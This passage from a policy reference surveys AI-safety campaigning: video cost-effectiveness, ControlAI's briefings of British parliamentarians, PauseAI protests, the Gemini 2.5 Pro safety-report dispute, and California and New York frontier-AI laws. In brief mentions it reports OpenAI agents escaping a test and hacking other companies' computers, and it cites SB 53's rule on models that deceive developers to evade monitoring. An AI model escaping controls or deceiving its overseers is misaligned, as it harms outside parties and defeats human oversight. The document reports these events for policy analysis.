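The weights also exaggerate the channels' advantage over ordinary advertising. Abramovitch estimates that good channels deliver 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar and a Super Bowl advertisement about 24, after tripling the advertisement's score for its mostly American audience. On that basis, Miles delivers about 16 times as much per dollar as the advertisement. Without any weights, he delivers about 4 times as much, at 31.6 minutes per dollar compared with 8. That is still a good result, particularly since the advertisement's figure leaves out the cost of making it.

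Minutes may also be the wrong thing to count. Someone's first minute on AI risk may well teach them more than their hundredth, but the formula gives both the same weight. When another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first and Miles came seventh. Abramovitch replies that nobody changes career because of a 30-second clip. That is plausible, but it is an argument about what viewers go on to do, which the formula doesn't measure.

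Abramovitch published his spreadsheet, invited people to enter their own weights and warned against moving large sums based on it. Others were less cautious. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a programme for twenty creators as "attention arbitrage", on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety videos and had suggested running such a fellowship at Mox, so it had a stake in the result.

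### From watching to acting

A few video makers and campaigners have tried to measure more than attention. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places warnings in newspapers and other media, wrote in the same comments that about 22% of people surveyed before and after exposure lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. The group applied such rates to circulation figures and estimates that it has persuaded 1.8 million people. The survey rate is a useful measure of belief, but the total is probably much too high, because most people who buy a newspaper skip most of it. The founder concedes that the audience figures may be somewhat high.

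The clearest case of a video moving viewers to act comes from Siliconversations, a small channel that made a video solely to get people to email their representatives through a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. According to Trazzi, about 80,000 views produced 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that far more people watched, but it produced fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations kept asking viewers to send emails throughout its video, while most videos explain the danger and leave a link in the description.

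This was not a fair test because the two channels have different audiences, and loyal fans of a small channel may be more willing to do what it asks. A channel could easily run a fair test by showing half its viewers a version that asks them throughout to send an email and the other half a version that asks only at the end, then counting the emails from each group. The Rational Animations video could easily score higher on the formula, because it held more people's attention for longer, but a campaigner who needs a legislator to get many emails before a vote would choose the other video.

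## Briefing politicians and protesting in the street: Britain

It is easier for a politician to ignore an email than a visitor. ControlAI, which built the email tool used in the Siliconversations video, also sends staff to brief British politicians in person. PauseAI works mostly from outside Parliament, with marches and open letters. Both groups want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, so their campaigns in Britain allow a fairly direct comparison of the two methods.

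### How ControlAI briefs a politician

ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts among them. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to the rest as well. When someone didn't reply, she wrote again, often several times. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her.

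Meetings last about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez opens by saying that Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, and hands over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement with its list of signers. She avoids opening with the extinction claim as her own because a stranger who makes it has to prove it on the spot. Once the politician has read the names, she explains why the signers are worried, starting with how engineers train AI models. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

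She then asks the politician to publicly sign a three-sentence statement. Signatories first repeat the experts' warning about extinction. They then praise specialised AI but say superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. Before leaving, she asks which colleague she should see next.

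This wording makes signing less risky than it sounds. Signers report what experts have said about extinction without having to assert it themselves. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party. ControlAI wants a ban, but the statement doesn't mention one, so signing it doesn't amount to supporting a ban. García Martínez writes in a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, that conversations moved on to prohibition as politicians came to understand the issue, and that some now call for it openly.

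MPs and their staff had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word and got its signatures. This does not necessarily contradict the British message trial, where extinction was the worst subject for getting people to act, because the trial used a short text and ControlAI used 45-minute conversations backed by famous names.

García Martínez also found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP has three to five staff, many of whom are busy with constituents' problems. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Party mattered less than she expected. Another politician interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez has since tried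 to suggest next steps earlier in the meeting.

### How many signed

By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. In the fullest count, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three ControlAI employees did the work. Both writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

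Of the politicians ControlAI met who had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5% signed after the meeting. Among the first 70 or so, the rate was one in three. If both figures are right and each meeting involved one politician, roughly 60% of those met later must have signed. ControlAI may have become more persuasive, or the names already on the list may have reassured politicians. Supporters had also begun introducing colleagues, who were probably easier to convince than strangers. These rates exclude politicians who never agreed to a meeting.

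Signatures came in more slowly after December 2025, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The total rose by about 11 a month between mid-May 2025, when about 23 politicians (a third of 70) had signed, and December, when it passed 100. It then rose by about five a month until May 2026, and at the end of July Fortune (2026) still put it at "more than 125". By then ControlAI was spending more of its time on debates and amendments, and the most receptive politicians may have signed first.

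The two writers compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited politicians unusually quickly for its size. Four of the campaigns show how loosely signatures are connected to results:

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | Debates and proposed laws |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 | About 5½ years | Its bill stalled in 2025 |
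| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | A referendum in 2016 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3½ years | Climate Change Act 2008 |

The People's Pledge had the fewest signers but helped bring about one of the largest results, along with many other causes. Polls already showed 61% support for a referendum, party leaders risked losing votes and seats, and in October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for one. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI's British supporters have sent about 10,000 emails, which are credited with five to ten signatures. ControlAI has about 46 signers in the House of Commons, or about 7% of MPs, which is enough to start a debate but far too few to pass a law the government opposes.

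### Who meets ministers

Ministers decide which bills the government backs, and lgonza and a co-author used official disclosures to see whom ministers met between late 2024 and the end of 2025. They found 530 meetings about AI with industry or its allies and roughly one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then responsible for AI, held 314 of these. It met industry 8.7 times for each meeting with anyone else. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. These figures don't match exactly, since 8.7 times 28 is about 244, not 314, but industry had far more meetings either way.

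Many of these meetings may have been about investment or government contracts rather than safety rules, and the writers note that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. ControlAI had also chosen to focus on ordinary MPs and members of the unelected House of Lords. The count still shows a weakness in that choice, because a politician persuaded in a 45-minute briefing then has to persuade a minister who hears from companies several times a week.

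### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI's British branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest before 2025. On 28 February 2026, according to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, demanding that company heads publicly support a pause. PauseAI called it the largest protest yet focused on AI. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on present harms, and said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which suggests that about 150 people came through PauseAI. The marchers Transformer asked about that week's biggest AI news had not been following it, so the march had drawn some people who don't watch the industry closely.

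A few campaigners had already tried a more drastic tactic, the hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop its race to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, the video maker, and Denys Sheremet then stopped eating outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi gave up after a week, having nearly fainted twice, and Sheremet continued for longer.

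Google DeepMind told The Verge that safety was a top priority and that people would hold different views about AI, but it did not make the promise. Anthropic gave no public answer. Google would have given up little by agreeing to Trazzi's request, because the promise would have taken effect only if its rivals joined in. Hassabis later said he would support slowing down if others did too, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for. There is no good evidence that the strike influenced him.

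### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI combined the two methods when it recruited politicians to complain about Google's broken promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had pledged to publish reports on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and within days offered the model to all its free users.

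According to TIME, a Google executive then said the model was "experimental" and that a report would come with the full launch. Google published a short document 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added 17 pages of test results showing "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

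On 30 June several dozen PauseAI supporters held a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind's London office. Members also emailed their MPs asking them to sign a letter to Hassabis. PauseAI published the letter on 29 August, signed by 60 parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. As Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the signers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested.

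Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that examines frontier models. It then told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. Google had not answered when asked earlier whether it had shared the model with governments, so the letter, or the press interest in it, led the company to disclose at least one new fact.

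The Seoul pledge set no deadline for a report, and Google did eventually publish one, so it is less clear than the letter suggested that Google broke the pledge. There is a stronger case that Google broke a promise it made at the White House in July 2023. According to Fortune (2025), Google agreed there to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Calling the model experimental was a weak excuse when hundreds of millions of people could use it. Among other companies, TIME notes, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days late. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

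Google did better with its next major model. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card, announced that the institute had received early access, and named three outside companies that had assessed the model. This met part of what the politicians wanted, but they can't claim much of the credit. Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer, and the code requires safety reports and, in many cases, outside evaluation, so Google had reason to improve even without the politicians' letter.

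PauseAI gathered 60 names much faster than ControlAI gathered its first 60. Its request was also easier to accept, because a politician only had to agree that a company should keep its word, and could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### Whether radicals help moderates

ControlAI's staff depend on politicians taking them seriously, and a protest that annoyed the public could make that harder. It could also make ControlAI look reasonable by comparison, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect.

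In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups affect support for moderate ones. In online experiments with 2,772 people, participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same animal rights or climate movement. Participants became more supportive of the moderate group when the radical group used tactics such as blocking traffic, but not when it merely had more extreme aims.

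Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who missed the news. Some of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, so its climate ties are relevant here too.

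Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them, because people identified less with the activists.

None of this research covers AI, and it probably has little bearing on the marches so far. A lawful march barely disrupts anyone, and a hunger striker harms mainly himself. The effect also depends on people telling the groups apart. British adults had decades to form an opinion of Friends of the Earth, but few have heard of ControlAI. ControlAI also wants to ban superintelligence, so it differs from the protest group mostly in its tactics. Finally, the experiments measured the public's reaction, while ControlAI's work depends on what a few hundred politicians think.

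In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent American protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. A movement with a violent fringe therefore has practical as well as moral reasons to disown it quickly.

In November 2025, Stop AI, an American group to which Reichstadter belonged, said that a member had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it feared he might attack employees of AI companies. It expelled him and alerted the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. PauseAI condemned the firebombing of Altman's house. Both responses were right, but neither group can fully control who joins its chat server or what they do afterwards.

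### What Britain has made law

In early December 2026 Britain still had no law specifically for frontier models. TIME reported that ministers had delayed their plans in early 2025 to stay closer to the Trump administration. In January 2026 the government told the Lords, in answer to a question about superintelligence, that it was still relying on existing regulators, advised by the AI Security Institute, according to the record on Westminster Brief.

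ControlAI has changed what Parliament discusses. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on superintelligence that same month and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from attack. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

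Sobel went further in September with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict steps towards it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It is a private member's bill, which an individual MP introduces without government backing, and such bills very rarely become law.

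The government then moved partly in the same direction. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider using the cyber bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. A week later the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) says it gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Both descriptions may be fair, because ministers plan to settle much of the detail in later regulations.

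Campaigners can claim only part of the credit for this. ControlAI had raised loss of control with MPs working on the same bill, and PauseAI had been lobbying for reports of novel AI cyberattacks to go to the AI Security Institute. But OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July, and the government had its own experts. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November of a "dangerous tipping point", he cited the institute and his conversations with the heads of AI labs (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but under Burnham's predecessor.

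Burnham plans to pursue his global pact on human control of AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that this will come before any dedicated British law. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further and rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become normal. Reynolds's main reason, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026), is that developers might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

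Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union has placed legal duties on frontier developers since August 2025 and they still sell models there, which gives his view some support. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company would lose far more by leaving it. Reynolds's worry is reasonable for a strict British law, but much less so for a testing duty similar to what developers already do elsewhere.

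More British signatures alone would not remove that worry, because it concerns how American companies would respond. ControlAI has been looking for allies abroad. lgonza and a co-author report that one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and that a slightly larger American effort briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

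## The campaigns for state AI safety laws in California and New York

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state is better placed to regulate them than Britain, whose ministers doubt that one medium-sized country can set rules for American AI companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 it passed a much milder one, SB 53, which he signed. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills, so comparing them shows fairly precisely what campaigners gave up to get a law.

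### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was roughly five times what outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers, before they began training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it.

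Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if caused by an attack on critical infrastructure or by a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight, as well as comparable harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement about it.

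The state's attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the penalty could be up to $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one.

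Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wiener's original version called for developers to make a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model did not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The final version called for reasonable care, the standard negligence law already applies to drivers and doctors.

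### The campaign and the veto

The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk supported it, as did the actors' union and more than 100 employees of AI companies. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised to do, according to *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* from ASIS International. This was a good argument because Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had signed the Seoul pledge that May.

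OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill anyway, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules on AI that affect national security. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead writer of *AI 2027*, and another former OpenAI employee replied that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when there was an actual bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, and the legislature made several. It dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it.

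The most serious objection concerned models that anyone can download. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies of their models from causing critical harm, even copies they no longer controlled. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers and cut them off, but a company that publishes its models, as Meta does, can do neither, so it might have decided that publishing was too risky. Supporters could answer that this was the bill's purpose, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall is worse than one its developer can switch off. But academics and small companies depended on free models, and nobody had shown that the models available in 2024 were dangerous enough to justify losing them.

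Critics also said that nobody knew what "reasonable care" meant for a technology without established safety standards. The bill required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers, which is a sensible start but works badly if all the developers are careless.

According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, regardless of whether anyone was using it for something risky.

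The objection about size does not explain very well why Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and spares smaller companies most of its duties. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 much more in its requirements and penalties, which were also the industry's main concerns.

### From liability to transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of SB 1047's best-known critics, was one of the group's three leaders. Their final report, in June 2025, focused mainly on making companies disclose what they do. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* summarises the approach as evidence-building and standard disclosures rather than prescriptive controls.

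There is a reasonable case for requiring transparency first. A legislature cannot write a good testing standard without knowing how companies test, and a court cannot judge reasonable care without knowing what is normal practice. Both can get this information once companies have to publish their methods and report their accidents. The drawback is that a company with bad safety practices can still comply with a transparency law, as long as it describes them accurately.

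Wiener had started 2025 with a small bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster for researchers. A few weeks after the report came out, he added its main recommendations to the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for this. The report also made a second veto awkward, since Newsom would have had to reject his own experts' advice.

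The industry still won substantial concessions in the drafting. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. For models used only internally, companies could send their risk assessments to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. The bill also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

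CalMatters' *SB 53* preserves the bill's earlier wording, which would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The final law does not require audits, and companies must describe how they "approach" a list of subjects.

Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The last cuts to the bill came so late that some of these positions may have been out of date. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following Europe's code of practice or by working with federal testers. OpenAI got a narrower version, under which California may accept federal rules on incident reports if they are at least as strict as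 its own. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

Anthropic gave up little by supporting the law, because it already published a safety framework. But the law affects competition less than critics who allege regulatory capture usually suggest, because its revenue threshold leaves small rivals with only light obligations.

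### New York starts strict and ends close to California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished its own bill. State senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it with assemblyman Alex Bores, who soon became the first target of the AI industry's election spending. The act shared an important rule with SB 1047: a developer could not release a model that it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Fines could reach $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

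New York lets the governor negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature then passes them as an amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act under such an agreement on 19 December 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that text from California's law replaced much of the original bill. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut fines by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

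The sponsors kept some stricter rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's memo, which commits the state to requiring incident reports within 72 hours. New York also created an office in its financial regulator to run the law, write further rules and charge large developers for the office's costs. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each safety subject, while the final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A regulator could interpret New York's wording as requiring more.

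### What the three texts say

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a detailed safety framework and follow it |
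| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the most serious risks | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
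| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The Californian law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any risk assessment of models it uses internally, normally every three months. Making false statements about any of this is a violation, unless the company acted reasonably and in good faith.

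SB 53 would have settled part of the dispute over Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose of giving them access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could claim that exception, but the claim would be hard to defend for a product open to the general public.

The incident-reporting rules are much narrower than they sound. A company must report theft of a model or loss of control over it only if this kills or injures someone. It must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk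 has materially increased.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into other companies' computers. Nobody was hurt, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's rule about deception could plausibly have required a report. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents evaded security without deceiving anyone at the company. SB 1047 would have made that argument much harder, because it counted a critical failure of a company's controls, or a model acting without a user's request, as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that SB 53's drafters deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. An incident reporting system is most useful when it collects near misses, and this change excluded many of them.

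SB 53's whistleblower rules meet part of what "A Right to Warn" asked for in 2024. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety even if the company has broken no law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only people whose job involves managing the most serious risks, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Other employees have to rely on older laws, and the rules give nobody a right to speak to the press.

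Every company that trains a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but both states can fine only those with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but no product yet could conceal an incident without being fined under either law.

### How the duties change a company's decision

In the inequality from the start of this reference, a company adopts a safety practice if *B* + *qL* is greater than *K* + *D*. Publishing frameworks and test results raises *B*, because customers and recruits can compare companies. It also raises *q*, the chance of being caught, because outsiders can notice a broken promise. Incident reports and whistleblower protection also raise *q*, and the fines raise *L*.

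In the earlier example, a company was deciding whether to spend three months on outside testing, with $15 million on the left side and $45 million on the right. If the company has promised the testing in its framework, SB 53 can add one $1 million fine for breaking the promise. Even if the company is certain to be caught, the fine raises the left side only to $16 million. For a company with just enough revenue to face the full duties, the fine is 0.2% of a year's sales.

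SB 1047's penalties alone would not have been enough either. A 5% chance of the $150 million penalty adds 7.5 to the left side, still far below 45. But SB 1047 would also have required every large developer to take reasonable care and pass an audit. If auditors and courts had treated three months of testing as part of reasonable care, the bill would have lowered *D*, the cost of falling behind rivals. SB 53 and the RAISE Act lower *D* only for writing and publishing documents, which never delayed anyone much, so a developer that tests for three months still falls behind one that tests for three days and reports it honestly.

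Fining a company for breaking its own framework can also encourage it to promise less. Both states let a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What has changed in practice

Lawmakers acknowledged in the opening findings of both laws that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. So the laws' main effect has been to stop companies from quietly dropping the practice. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document, so the state can enforce only the promises in the compliance framework. Europe's code of practice also makes it hard to credit California alone with any improvement in what companies publish.

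Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk, allegedly without the protections against misbehaviour that its framework required. OpenAI said the framework required those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. Because of SB 53, the dispute was about a possible violation of state law and not just the company's conduct, though an ambiguous promise is hard to enforce.

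California appears not to have fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026. The closest it has come to enforcement is a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These accusations overlap with SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to follow their frameworks. The case could therefore show how much the state can use a company's published promises. A court order limiting how OpenAI tests its models would matter more to the company than a million-dollar fine.

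Campaigners cannot sue for these penalties, because SB 53 leaves that to the attorney general. Three days before Bonta acted, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's general law against unfair business practices (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In the complaint, they say that OpenAI took days to discover its agents' escape in July, and that companies were later investigating thousands of similar events. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which could be difficult for campaign groups, and judges rarely order a whole industry to stop. But the lawsuit shows that some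 campaigners did not think SB 53 gave them enough legal options.

Outsiders also cannot tell how well incident reporting is working. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the first anonymised summaries are not due until 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Companies' complaints about a costly patchwork of state laws are weak for these two laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* expects the shared definitions to ease compliance, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, stresses that New York has created another distinct standard, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. A company can meet both states' deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, and a business with $500 million in revenue can afford the staff. The complaint would be stronger if New York's new office wrote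 detailed rules that conflicted with California's, or if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

### Washington against the states

The industry has responded to state laws more broadly by seeking preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors, state attorneys general, musicians, child safety groups and AI safety campaigners objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

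The margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter, had nearly agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. After Blackburn withdrew, the provision was clearly going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The breadth of the coalition contributed more to the result than fear of extinction did, which fits the finding from the message experiments that near-term harms persuade more people.

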